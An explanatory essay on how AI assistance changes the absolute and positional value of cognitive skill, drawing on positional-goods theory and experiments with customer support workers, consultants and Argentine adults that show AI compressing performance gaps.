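# The absolute and positional value of cognitive skill when AI assistance is widespread

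## What a skill produces and how it ranks its holder

Cognitive skill is the ability to do mental work well, such as drafting a contract, finding the fault in a program or diagnosing a patient. A skill's *absolute value* is the worth of what it produces, regardless of what other people can do. A good translation, for example, is just as useful to its reader if everyone else could have produced it. A skill can also have *positional value*, which comes from its holder having more of it than others do. The translator may win a contract, a university post or the respect of colleagues because other translators are worse.

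Someone who studies hard usually produces more and moves up the ranking. AI assistance can improve a person's output without improving their position. If a chatbot helps a weak writer a great deal and a strong writer a little, both write better, but the strong writer's lead shrinks. Studies have found both *compression*, a fall in the performance gap between stronger and weaker people when both use AI, and *widening*, a rise in that gap. How much either matters to the people involved depends on how much their rewards already came from output and how much from rank.

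### Where the idea of a positional good comes from

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where he asked why decades of economic growth had disappointed the people it enriched. Factories can keep making more shoes per worker, but nobody can make more Old Masters or unspoilt countryside, and an organisation has room for only so many leaders. In the part of the book titled *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, Hirsch argues that growth therefore cannot satisfy the desire for distinction, exclusive access or leadership posts.

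Hirsch never precisely defined positional goods. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs his definition as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term, unless quality falls. Access to them depends on how a person ranks against others in something else, usually income, or qualifications in the case of jobs. When more people take degrees to compete for the same number of senior posts, employers screen harder and candidates study longer for jobs that once required less education. Hirsch thought this wasteful, writing that "if everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better" (quoted in Drissen, *A Losing Game*).

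Robert Frank, also an economist, shifted the emphasis from scarcity to comparison. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) offers a choice between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. But most choose four weeks' holiday where others get six over two weeks where others get one. Frank argues that rank matters for both goods, but much more for houses. In *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, Frank (2008) notes that once some job candidates turn up in expensive tailored suits, the others become less likely to impress, even though their own suits are no worse than before.

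The definition that fits skill most closely comes from the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, in *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006). For them a good is positional when its value to the person who has it depends on that person's place in the distribution of the good. Education is their leading case. Skill is not fixed in supply, so it is not itself a positional good in Hirsch's sense, but it is often the means of reaching one. (Brighouse and Swift call the value that depends on rank "absolute" too, meaning everything the good is worth to its holder. Their usage is wider than the one adopted above.)

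They thought education had value beyond what it did for a person's rank. The abstract of an earlier draft, which Harry Brighouse (2004) posted in *More on Positional Goods*, says that some goods have both positional and non-positional value. In *Note Biografiche*, Hirsch's son Donald looks back on the book after twenty-five years and gives the example of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which put its course materials online free but stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education. Anyone could have the lectures, but the number of places at MIT did not change.

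Writers disagree about whether one person's positional gain must equal another's loss. Hirsch described positional competition as zero-sum. Drissen prefers "win-lose", meaning that one party gains only by making another worse off, but the amounts need not match. The philosopher Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, goes further and denies that education is truly positional as a route to employment. A better-educated population may create more jobs, so that people near the bottom of the ranking get more out of their schooling without moving up. He imagines a policy that holds back the most educated, which opens five jobs to the less educated but prevents six from being created. His objection is good where the number of jobs can grow, but much weaker where a university admits a set number of students or a court has nine judges.

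### Prizes, places and prestige

Rank pays in at least three ways, and AI does not act on them alike.

A prize goes to whoever comes top, however small the margin. Freiman compares such goods to starting gates in a race, where moving every gate forward by the same distance changes no runner's chance of winning the gold medal. An AI tool that added the same amount to everyone's score would likewise leave everyone's chance of the prize unchanged. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) models work as a contest in which each rank carries a set reward. The model implies that more capable AI never lowers, and may raise, the average performance that contestants of each ability aim for. Whoever runs the contest may therefore get better entries, but the total reward shared among the contestants stays the same.

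Scarce places, such as university seats or senior posts, go to the candidates above a cut-off. Suppose ten candidates compete for three good jobs, and employers hire the three with the most education. Tyssedal uses this case against Brighouse and Swift's claim that levelling down the education of those at the top benefits those with less. He argues that if the gap between the third and fourth candidates narrows, the same three people still get the jobs. If all ten have equal education, there are still only three jobs, and employers must choose in some other way, which nobody can say in advance whom it will favour. The argument also applies when AI compresses differences in skill, but it assumes that employers can see the ranking perfectly. In practice they infer ability from degrees, tests and letters, a problem that Michael Spence's signalling model addresses, and the closer the candidates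 are in ability, the more often employers will rank them wrongly.

Prestige is the regard of other people. The number of people who can have it is not fixed, and Freiman argues that the total amount is not fixed either, because people seek it in different fields. A philosopher's standing does not suffer when a doctor publishes in a medical journal. If AI evens out performance in one field, some people in it may be able to seek prestige in another. They can still lose something, because the comparisons that matter most are local. Frank argues that pay within firms varies less than workers' contributions do, since the most productive accept less than they contribute in return for ranking near the top, and the least productive receive extra for ranking near the bottom. If he is right, a tool that levels performance inside an office takes away the high rank for which its best workers had given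 up some pay.

### Three workers with and without AI

The same tool can be good or bad for the same person, as in this invented example. Three workers do the same job and sell their output at a price of 1 per unit, so without AI their earnings equal their output.

| Worker | Output and earnings without AI | Output with AI | Earnings with AI, price 1 | Earnings with AI, price 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
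| Weakest | 40 | 85 | 85 | 51 |
| Middle | 70 | 95 | 95 | 57 |
| Best | 100 | 105 | 105 | 63 |

If the price is fixed, every worker gains, and the weakest gains by far the most. The gap between the best and weakest workers compresses from 60 units to 20, but the best worker has no financial reason to mind.

But total output has gone from 210 units to 285, and buyers may not want that much more at the old price. If the price falls to 0.6, the weakest worker still earns 11 more than before, while the middle worker loses 13 and the best loses 37. Buyers get 75 more units and spend 39 less. The best worker is worse off once the price drops below about 0.95, the middle worker below about 0.74, and the weakest below about 0.47. The workers rank in the same order as before, and the best is still paid by the unit, but each unit sells for less because the others can now produce more.

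Suppose the three compete for a single prize, and judges score each of them with an independent, bell-shaped random error. The error has a *standard deviation* (SD) of 15 units, which means that about two-thirds of errors are smaller than 15 units. The difference between two scores then has an SD of $\sqrt{15^2+15^2}\approx 21.2$. Without AI, the best worker leads the weakest by 60 units, or 2.8 of these SDs, and outscores them about 99.8% of the time. With AI, the lead is 20 units, or 0.94 SDs, and the best worker outscores the weakest about 83% of the time. The best worker's chance of outscoring the middle worker falls from 92% to 68%. The order of true ability is the same with AI, but scoring error makes the weaker worker win much more often.

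The organisers could restore the old odds by making the contest longer. Because the lead is a third of what it was, the random error must also fall to a third. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so they would need to average nine rounds instead of one. This argument also leads to Hirsch's lengthening obstacle course. Contests can need a great many rounds even without AI. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a study of forecasting tournaments, attributes only a tiny share of the variation in one tournament's scores to skill, and calculates that it takes 100 questions to reduce the chance that luck outweighs skill to about 16%.

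### How studies measure compression

The cleanest method is a randomised experiment. Researchers measure each person's *baseline ability*, meaning how well they do the task, or a test of it, without AI. They then give AI to some people at random and compare the results. A common way to write the comparison is

$$Y_i = a + bT_i + cX_i + dT_iX_i + e_i$$

where $Y_i$ is a person's score, $T_i$ is 1 for people with AI and 0 for people without it, $X_i$ is baseline ability and $e_i$ is random error. Without AI, one extra point of ability goes with $c$ extra points of score. With AI it goes with $c+d$. A negative $d$ therefore indicates compression and a positive $d$ widening, unless $d$ is so negative that the order of the workers flips. In the example above $c$ is 1 and $d$ is −2/3.

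Workers with access to an AI tool don't all use it equally. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, sorted workers into fifths by their average customer ratings before the tool arrived. The lowest-rated fifth had a usage rate of 39.3%, compared with 18.3% for the highest-rated. If the lowest-rated workers gain most from access, that may be partly because they use the tool more often, so the study estimates the effect of use separately.

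Whether AI narrows the gap between workers can also depend on how the gap is measured. If AI raises one worker's output from 40 units to 60 and another's from 100 to 130, the weaker worker gains 50% and the stronger 30%, so the gap narrows in relative terms. But the absolute gap grows from 60 units to 70. Which measure matters depends on how the workers are rewarded, and if they are paid by the unit, the absolute gap determines the difference in their pay.

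Many studies state gains in standard deviations (SDs) rather than units or percentages, which allows comparison across tasks with different scales. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) summarises an online experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023) with 444 college-educated professionals. Access to ChatGPT raised the quality of their output by about 0.45 SD and cut the time they took by about 0.83 SD, with larger gains for those who had started lower. The choice of SD affects the result. The three workers' outputs have an SD of 30 without AI and 10 with it, and the gap between best and weakest is two SDs in both cases. An analyst who divided each gap by the SD of its own condition would therefore find no compression. Dividing both gaps by the SD without AI shows the compression.

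Ceilings can also compress the gap between stronger and weaker performers. If graders can award at most 10 out of 10, someone who scores 9 unaided can gain only one point, while someone who scores 4 can gain six, so the compression may exist only in the marks. In other cases the compression is real, because the work itself cannot get much better. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) found that a better model mainly helped weaker users, and attributed this to diminishing returns for people already near the limit of performance.

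Regression to the mean is harder to spot. Anyone who does unusually badly on one test was probably unlucky as well as weak, and will tend to do better next time with no help from anybody. *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) works through a case with a population average of 50, a variance (the square of the SD) of 100 between people and a further variance of 64 from measurement error. A person who scores 70 at first should expect, without any treatment,

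$$50 + \frac{100}{164}\times 20 \approx 62.2$$

on the second occasion. By the same arithmetic a person who scores 30 should expect about 37.8. Put a chatbot between the two tests and it will seem to have lifted the weak and dragged down the strong, even if nobody switched it on.

Plotting each person's gain against their starting score does not help, because the starting score is part of the gain. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, a methods paper on brain stimulation, describes how this alone produces a negative correlation. This has misled medical researchers. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, many trials of blood pressure drugs reported that patients with the highest pressure benefited most, but the pattern disappeared under more suitable analysis. *When correcting for regression to the mean is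 worse than no correction* (2025) proposes treating a negative correlation as meaningful only if it is clearly more negative than unreliable measurement alone would produce.

A randomised control group removes most of the bias from regression to the mean, since people without AI drift towards the average just as people with it do. But sorting people by one noisy test creates a bias in the other direction. Some able people end up in the weak group and some weak people in the able group, which makes any real difference between the groups' gains look smaller. Averaging many earlier results, as the Alibaba study did with customer ratings, makes the sorting more reliable.

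### Licences

In some occupations the law also decides who may compete. An *occupational licence* is the legal permission a person needs to do a given kind of work for pay. Typically a legislature passes the statute, and a board, often made up largely of members of the occupation, sets the examinations, admits newcomers and disciplines those who fall short. The acts that a licence reserves to its holders, such as prescribing a drug, are its *scope of practice*. A licence is more restrictive than a certificate, which shows customers that someone has passed a test but leaves everyone else free to offer the same service.

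One standard explanation for licensing is that it protects the public. Patients and clients often cannot judge a doctor or a lawyer before hiring one, or even afterwards, and a mistake may be irreversible. A minimum standard keeps out the people most likely to do harm. The other explanation is that licensing protects incumbents. Fewer competitors mean higher fees, and practitioners with a lot at stake will lobby harder than customers who each lose a little. In Hirsch's terms, a licence creates scarcity by social means, because practitioners must hold one of a limited number of places rather than just be good enough. Both explanations can be true, since a rule can keep out quacks and raise fees at once. Deciding which mattered more requires evidence on why legislatures adopt such laws.

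Suppose that the three workers are in a licensed occupation and that the board's standard is 70. The weakest worker scores 40 unaided, too low to practise, but reaches 85 with AI. That is well above the middle worker's unaided score when the board licensed them. This weakens the case for excluding the weakest worker if the standard is meant to protect the public, but gives incumbents more reason to defend the standard if it is meant to protect them. A board can fairly reply that 85 is an average, and that an average can hide the rare disastrous errors the board is worried about.

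## Customer support workers: the weakest gained most

The best-known evidence of compression in a real workplace comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers who answered technical questions by online chat for a large company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small business owners in the United States. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and workers spent most of that time diagnosing the problem.

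The company gave some of these workers an AI tool that followed the chat and suggested replies, along with links to the company's technical documents. It ran on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Workers could send, edit or ignore each suggested reply.

### How a staggered rollout identifies the effect

Workers got the tool at different times, mostly for practical reasons. Each first needed a three-hour online training session, and the only two people who ran the sessions had other full-time duties. The company had also limited its budget for the costly and little-tried technology. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that service would not suffer. In October 2020 about 5% of the workers on an average team had the tool, and by January 2021 about 70% did.

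This allowed Brynjolfsson and colleagues to compare workers who had the tool with others who did the same job in the same month without it. They measured productivity as customer problems resolved per hour. Workers who got the tool had resolved 2.0 problems an hour before getting it, against 1.7 for those who never got it, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading.

The researchers therefore compared changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one worker goes from 2.0 problems an hour to 2.5 after getting the tool, while colleagues without it go from 1.7 to 1.9 over the same months. The worker improved by 0.5, but 0.2 of that would probably have happened anyway, which leaves 0.3 as the effect of the tool. As a regression, the comparison is

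$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the productivity of worker $i$ in month $t$, and $AI_{it}$ is 1 if that worker has the tool and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever is constant about a worker, $\delta_t$ absorbs whatever affects everyone in a given month, such as the tax season, and $X_{it}$ accounts for how long the worker has been in the job. The effect of access is $\beta$.

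By this estimate the tool raised productivity by 0.30 problems an hour, or about 15%. Without the adjustments for individual workers and their experience, the figure would have been 24%. Most of the gain came from speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. The share of problems they resolved rose by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points, and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

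The method assumes that both groups would have improved at the same rate without the tool. That might be false if managers first trained the people who were already improving fastest. As a check, the researchers predicted each worker's start date from when the first person on their team got access, and the estimated gain was larger, at 0.55 problems an hour. The company had also run a small randomised pilot with about 50 workers, with similar results. But the researchers had no information on the pilot's control group, so they compared the treated workers with everyone else who lacked the tool, which loses most of the benefit of randomising.

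### Large gains for the weakest, small losses for the best

The researchers ranked workers by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before the tool arrived, then divided them into fifths. With the tool, the lowest fifth resolved 0.5 more problems an hour, a gain of 36%, while the top fifth showed no significant change. The gap therefore narrowed in problems per hour as well as in percentages.

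Less experienced workers also gained more. Workers with less than a month in the job solved 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year gained nothing. The published summary puts the gain for less skilled and less experienced workers at 30%. The first draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, from April 2023, gave 34% for novices and 14% on average, and people still quote both sets of figures.

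Workers without the tool solved about 1.8 problems an hour when they started and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Workers who had it from their first day reached 2.5 in two months. Experienced workers therefore lost much of the lead over new recruits that those extra months on the job had given them. Customers also seem to have noticed better service. They had asked to speak to a manager in about 6% of chats, and that share fell by almost a quarter. The drop appeared to be larger for less skilled workers.

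With AI suggestions, the best workers resolved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may have distracted these workers, or tempted them to send an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. Even so, they came to follow the suggestions more over time, and did so as quickly as their weaker colleagues.

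The Alibaba experiment, *Generative AI in Action*, also found losses among the top workers, this time with random assignment. When the top fifth had the AI, their customers gave lower ratings and more of them came back with the same problem within three days. Alibaba's support workers handle several chats at once. With the AI, the best workers spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages, so the likely cause of the losses is that the AI disrupted their routine. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because similar losses appeared at two companies using different tools.

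Regression to the mean is a more serious worry for the software company's figures, because the ranking sorted workers by past performance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that productivity rose in the top, middle and bottom thirds of the ranking, whereas regression alone would have lowered the top third's productivity. Regression therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it could still account for some of the difference between the top and the bottom. The results by experience are less vulnerable to this problem, because months in the job are not a noisy score.

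### Copying tacit knowledge

*The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) describes the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which contained hundreds or thousands of if-then rules drawn from interviews with experts and had limited commercial success. One difficulty is that skilled people cannot state everything they know, and the know-how they use without writing it down is called *tacit knowledge*. The best support workers, for instance, ask more questions before they propose a fix, which takes longer at first but avoids solving the wrong problem. They also sense when a customer needs reassurance.

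The support tool's developers trained its model on the company's existing records of past chats rather than on interviews. The records were labelled with whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took, and the developers gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The model could then learn which questions and phrases tended to come before a good result, even if nobody could explain why they worked. When a customer told a novice that they could not log in, the tool suggested something close to what a top worker might have written. The suggestion could be new to the novice, but it resembled what top workers already did, which would explain why they gained so little.

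On average, workers followed 38% of the suggestions they received. The fifth of workers who followed the fewest in their first month gained about 10% in productivity, while the fifth who followed the most gained close to 25%. This is weak evidence for this account by itself, because the workers with the most to gain may have chosen to follow more suggestions.

Outages provide a better test of whether workers learned from the tool. The software occasionally failed for minutes or hours, and workers had to manage without it. If they had only been passing on its suggestions, they should have gone back to their old speed. Workers who had used the tool for just a month were not much faster during outages than before they had it. After three months, however, they finished chats faster than they had before, even without its help. This improvement appeared among workers who had followed the suggestions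 closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. So some workers seem to have learned from the tool. But outages were rare, which makes the estimates noisy, and the researchers could measure only how long these chats took, not whether the worker solved the problem.

Weaker workers also began to write more like the best ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored the similarity of texts from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical in meaning). Chats by strong and weak workers scored 0.55 without AI and 0.61 with it. Even a strong worker's own chats from before and after the tool arrived scored only 0.67 against each other, so the change is larger than it looks. The weaker workers' writing changed more, as one would expect if they were adopting the stronger workers' habits and the two groups were not simply pasting from the same source. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive,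 because the topics of the chats may have changed too.

The time savings also depended on the kind of problem. The tool shortened chats about payroll and accounts, which made up half of the total, by about 10%. It shortened chats about moderately rare problems by 14% and those about the rarest by 11%. Even novices already knew how to handle common problems such as password resets, and the model had few past chats about the rarest problems to learn from. The tool helped most with problems that an individual worker seldom saw but that somebody in the company had solved before.

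Some of the help the weaker workers received probably did not come from their colleagues. GPT-3 could write fluent American English before the developers trained it on support chats, and the tool made workers' English more fluent, especially in the Philippines. The tool also found relevant technical documents. Copied tacit knowledge probably explains part of the gain, but how much is unknown because the rollout did not include a version trained without the best workers' chats for comparison.

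### Who is paid for the copied knowledge

The company paid its support workers an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical worker's take-home pay. The bonuses reward workers for helping customers, but not for providing chats that the tool learns from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who had no data on individual pay, point out that top performers are more valuable to the company because the tool learns from their chats, and suggest that employers may need to pay workers for contributing to AI training.

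The absolute value of the best workers' skill rose because it now improved their colleagues' output as well as their own, but its positional value fell because those colleagues were catching up. The company gains the extra output because it owns what the tool produces, while the best workers lose some of their advantage. They could also lose money. Managers told the researchers that employers commonly raise bonus targets when too many workers meet them, so if novices improve, a top worker whose speed has not changed is more likely to miss the new target. It is not known whether this happened at the company, and the wider effects on wages also depend on how much support customers want.

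The company could also lose out if its best workers accept more suggestions, because they would write fewer original replies and later versions of the tool would have less to learn from when new problems appear. The study found no sign of this. Workers who joined later, and so got a more recent version, had similar gains in their first month. One manager reported that some contact centres had already assigned highly skilled workers to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones.

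### Two experiments that made compression the common view

Two experiments from 2023 helped make compression a general expectation about AI, rather than a finding from one company. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Noy and Zhang, studied 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. (The working paper cited earlier had 444.) Each participant did two short writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and were allowed to use it on the second. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used AI.

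ChatGPT cut the time people took by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%. It also made their grades on the first task less predictive of their grades on the second. The correlation between the two was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it. Because people were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT, regression to the mean can't explain the difference.

A third of the people offered ChatGPT said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Most of those who pasted in its text and then edited it spent no more than two minutes doing so, and users' grades were on average no higher than those of raw ChatGPT output. People of all abilities were handing in much the same text; the weak writers had not learned to write like the strong ones. A performance gap can therefore shrink without anyone's tacit knowledge passing to a colleague, so the narrower gap at the software company does not by itself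 show that such knowledge was passed on. Noy and Zhang also warn that their tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well, because they were short and self-contained and required neither exact facts nor knowledge of a particular company.

The second experiment, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, an elite workforce. Some of them had access to GPT-4, then the most capable model available. About half of the consultants did 18 tasks involved in developing a new product. Compared with the control group, those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. Consultants who had scored below average on an earlier task without AI improved by 43%, and those who had scored above average improved by 17%.

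These last two figures, which people often quote as the measure of how much AI narrowed the performance gap, compare consultants with their own earlier scores. The difference between 43% and 17% probably overstates the narrowing because of regression to the mean. A fairer measure would subtract the change among consultants in the control group who started at the same level.

The other consultants had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews. The researchers chose this problem because GPT-4 could not solve it reliably. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the limit of AI's abilities a "jagged technological frontier", because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. Knowing when to distrust the AI was valuable on this task, but consultants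 had much less chance to show that skill on the product tasks.

Ethan Mollick, who co-authored the study, wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that the gap between the two halves of the consultants had shrunk from 22% to 4%. He cited similar results for creative writing and law exams, and called AI a "leveler" of skills. But he also considered that AI might eventually help everyone by a similar amount, if early models were just too weak to help top performers, or that a few people with a gift for using it might stand out from the rest.

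A later review, *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), gives some reason for that caution. It finds that novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, but that results are mixed on complex ones. More than 70% of the experiments it covers used simple tasks, so the common view that novices gain most rests heavily on the kind of work most likely to support it. The studies also compared people whom employers had already selected for similar work, which makes them poorly suited to measuring gaps between education levels, as *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* points out.

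GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are all far behind current models, and the size of each effect is specific to the model that produced it. When people paste in the AI's answer, a better model raises everyone's grade and makes their own ability matter even less. The 19-point loss on the business problem is a poor guide to what would happen with a model that can solve it.

### When AI handles the case alone

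In all of these experiments, a person decided what to submit or send. If the AI's answer is good enough, a company can send it to the customer directly. On Taobao, the Alibaba shopping platform where the field experiment took place, customers already dealt first with a chatbot that looked up their orders and offered solutions from a fixed list. They could reach a person only if that failed. The platform received about 400,000 requests a day for after-sales chats.

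An arrangement like this changes the work left for people. At the software company, half of all chats were about payroll or account access, which workers knew well from practice. If AI took over those chats, people would spend their day on less familiar problems, and new recruits would have fewer easy chats to start on. The 15% average gain was measured across the full mix of cases in 2020 and 2021, so there is no reason to expect the same gain, or the same gap between strong and weak workers, once the routine half is gone.

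AI assistance may also change how many people have the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues roughly estimated that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work, even with a person answering every chat. But better service might lead more customers to ask for help, which would create work. The later hiring evidence covers young workers in general, not support workers specifically. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that US companies adopting AI reduced their hiring of junior employees aged 22 to 25 by 13%, while effects in Denmark were below 1%. If support work follows the American pattern, the novices who stood to gain most from the tool are also the people companies are most likely to stop hiring. Studies of compression would not show that loss, because they compare only people who have the job.

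## An experiment in Argentina: the gap between education levels

A tool that narrows the gaps among support workers at one company might not narrow the gap between people who went to university and people who left education after school. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Guillermo Cruces and four co-authors (2026) studied that wider gap outside any firm. In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina through survey companies. The 520 people in the less educated group had finished high school but had either not started a further degree or completed less than half of one. The 654 people in the more educated group had completed more than half.

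### A boss's email about late burgers

Each participant received an email from the boss of an invented business, with a short report attached. In one of the three versions, a burger delivery restaurant has two branches, North and South, and North's customers complain about delays. The boss asks whether the delivery platform is to blame, whether North has more orders, and whether anything else in the report explains the problem. Couriers take about as long for both branches, but North's kitchen needs 29 minutes per order and South's needs 18. A staffing table shows that this is because North's two grill cooks have been there for two weeks on average, compared with four months at South. A good reply works this out and proposes a realistic remedy. The task requires careful reading, some reasoning and clear writing, but no knowledge of restaurants.

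The experiment gave 562 randomly chosen participants access to a chat assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The assistant already had the report but not the boss's email, so participants had to tell it what the boss wanted to know. After a short tutorial, 84% of those with access used it. The control group was told not to seek outside help, but Cruces and colleagues estimate that 13% used AI anyway. That would make the measured benefit of AI slightly too small.

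Content counted for two-thirds of the score and writing for one-third. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, graded every reply ten times against a detailed marking scheme, and the researchers averaged the scores. An AI grader might favour AI prose, so two economics students also marked a tenth of the replies, without knowing who had used the assistant. The correlation between their marks and the model's was above 0.9.

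The researchers ranked participants within their own group, so AI users competed only with AI users of the same education level. The top third of each group received about $18 in gift cards, the middle third received half that, and the bottom third received nothing. The assistant therefore didn't raise the average reward, even though it greatly improved the average reply.

### Three-quarters of the gap closed

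All scores below are in standard deviations (SDs) above the average of less educated people without AI, using the same SD for every group on the task.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Task with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Follow-up, no AI on the task | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Follow-up, AI on the task | 0.171 | 0.371 | 0.200 |

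Access to the AI assistant raised less educated participants' scores by 1.242 SD and more educated participants' scores by 0.834 SD. This narrowed the gap between them by three-quarters, and the remaining gap could be due to chance (p = 0.110). Less educated participants with AI also scored much higher than more educated participants without it. Better prose explains only part of these results, because AI also helped participants find the cause of the problem. Without AI, 49.5% of the less educated and 64.7% of the more educated found it; with AI, 84.1% and 88.1% did. AI did save the more educated slightly more time, but this difference could be due to chance.

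The maximum mark of 10 could explain some of this narrowing, because 21% of the more educated AI users scored 9.75 or more, compared with 13% of the less educated. But an independent researcher also ranked the replies against each other and converted the results into Elo ratings, which have no maximum. With these ratings, the gap narrowed by a similar amount, so the maximum mark is unlikely to be the main explanation.

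An earlier British experiment found no narrowing of the gap between education levels. In *No Great Equalizer*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023) gave 1,041 working-age people three tasks in July 2023: improve a rude email, assess two opposing texts on basic income, and answer questions about a difficult passage. Encouraging people to use ChatGPT raised scores by 0.41 to 0.92 SD, depending on the task. It reduced differences within occupations in most cases, but not between occupations, and younger people gained more than older ones.

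Cruces and colleagues point out that, in the British study, people with more education did no better without AI, so there was no education gap to close. They had piloted their own tasks to make sure that schooling would matter. The fall of three-quarters therefore applies to work where educated people start with a clear lead, not to work in general. The two experiments also used models almost two years apart, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference in results.

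### Without the assistant

Participants lost access to the assistant as soon as they sent their replies. The boss, who had not read the email, then asked them in person to explain the problem briefly. Participants also answered two multiple-choice questions about the report.

In the follow-up, which participants did without AI, people who had used AI earlier did no worse than the control group. Less educated participants scored 0.171 SD higher if they had used the assistant. More educated participants scored 0.071 SD higher, which could be chance. Among people who had used AI, the more educated still led by 0.200 SD. This gap cannot be compared with the 0.139 SD gap on the task, because the two scores measure different things on different scales. In the control group's follow-up, the gap was 0.300 SD, and the difference between the two groups' gaps could easily be chance (p = 0.398). The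 experiment therefore gives no firm evidence that AI narrowed the gap in what people could do unaided.

In the follow-up, the less educated did better than the control group only at explaining the problem to the boss, not on the multiple-choice questions. They seem to have remembered the diagnosis, which the assistant had often supplied, but not the data behind it. The follow-up came minutes later and concerned the same business, so it could not show whether anyone would handle a new problem better. The researchers avoid the word "learning" for this reason.

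Follow-up scores differed greatly with how people had used the assistant. Cruces and colleagues divided AI users by how much of the task they asked for help with and how long they spent on it. Among those who asked for a lot of help, quick and slow workers wrote equally good replies, but in the follow-up the slow workers scored 0.732 SD and the quick ones 0.065 SD. The experiment did not assign people a pace, so the slow workers may have been more conscientious to begin with. But the pattern fits an experiment described in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas and Shukla, 2026), in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI. Those who handed most of the work to the AI scored below 40% on a later test, while those who asked for explanations or checked its output learned about as much as people without it.

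Longer studies are less encouraging for the people who gain most from assistance. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, describes a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers in which AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers'. On a later task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among the seniors, and the juniors showed no gain on average. Experienced people may also lose skill. After doctors at several hospitals began routinely using AI to look for growths in the bowel, their detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall.

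### Less skill needed, or more skill?

The assistant's chat logs help explain why the gap narrowed so much. On average, less and more educated users both sent about three messages and asked for help with about 61% of the task. This share was by far the best single predictor of a user's score, accounting for 42% of the variation. Asking for help required little more than passing on the boss's questions.

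More educated participants gave the assistant somewhat fuller instructions on how to reason about the problem than less educated participants did. They were also more likely to develop their request over several messages (22% against 14%) and less likely to submit the assistant's text without adding anything of their own (60% against 70%). Cruces and colleagues think these habits help explain the remaining gap, but this cannot be proved from the logs, since people who write better prompts may also be better at the task itself. Because the assistant did not have the email, prompting probably mattered more than it would with a tool that could read the user's inbox.

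This is a case of *simplification*, a change in technology that lowers the skill a task requires of the person doing it. Without AI, participants had to compare tables, rule out two tempting explanations and write a persuasive email, whereas with AI they had to tell it what the boss wanted and judge whether its answer made sense. Less educated participants could do this almost as well as more educated participants, but the follow-up provides little evidence that their own skill at diagnosis had caught up.

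The distinction matters to an employer choosing between two candidates. If the assistant is always available and usually right, the more educated candidate's extra skill adds little to this kind of output, so both its absolute and positional value on the task have fallen. The extra skill is worth paying for again when the assistant fails, or when someone has to defend the assistant's answer in a meeting.

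People may also come to differ in how well they use AI. In an experiment with students, *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found that AI narrowed the gaps between students with different grades and prior knowledge but opened a new gap between those who were good at working with it and those who were not.

### Knowing how good you are

Part of that skill is knowing when to trust the AI over yourself. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) measured this in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that the person in each was over 21. For half of the photographs, a randomly chosen group also saw an image classifier's estimate. The classifier was more accurate than about 94% of the participants.

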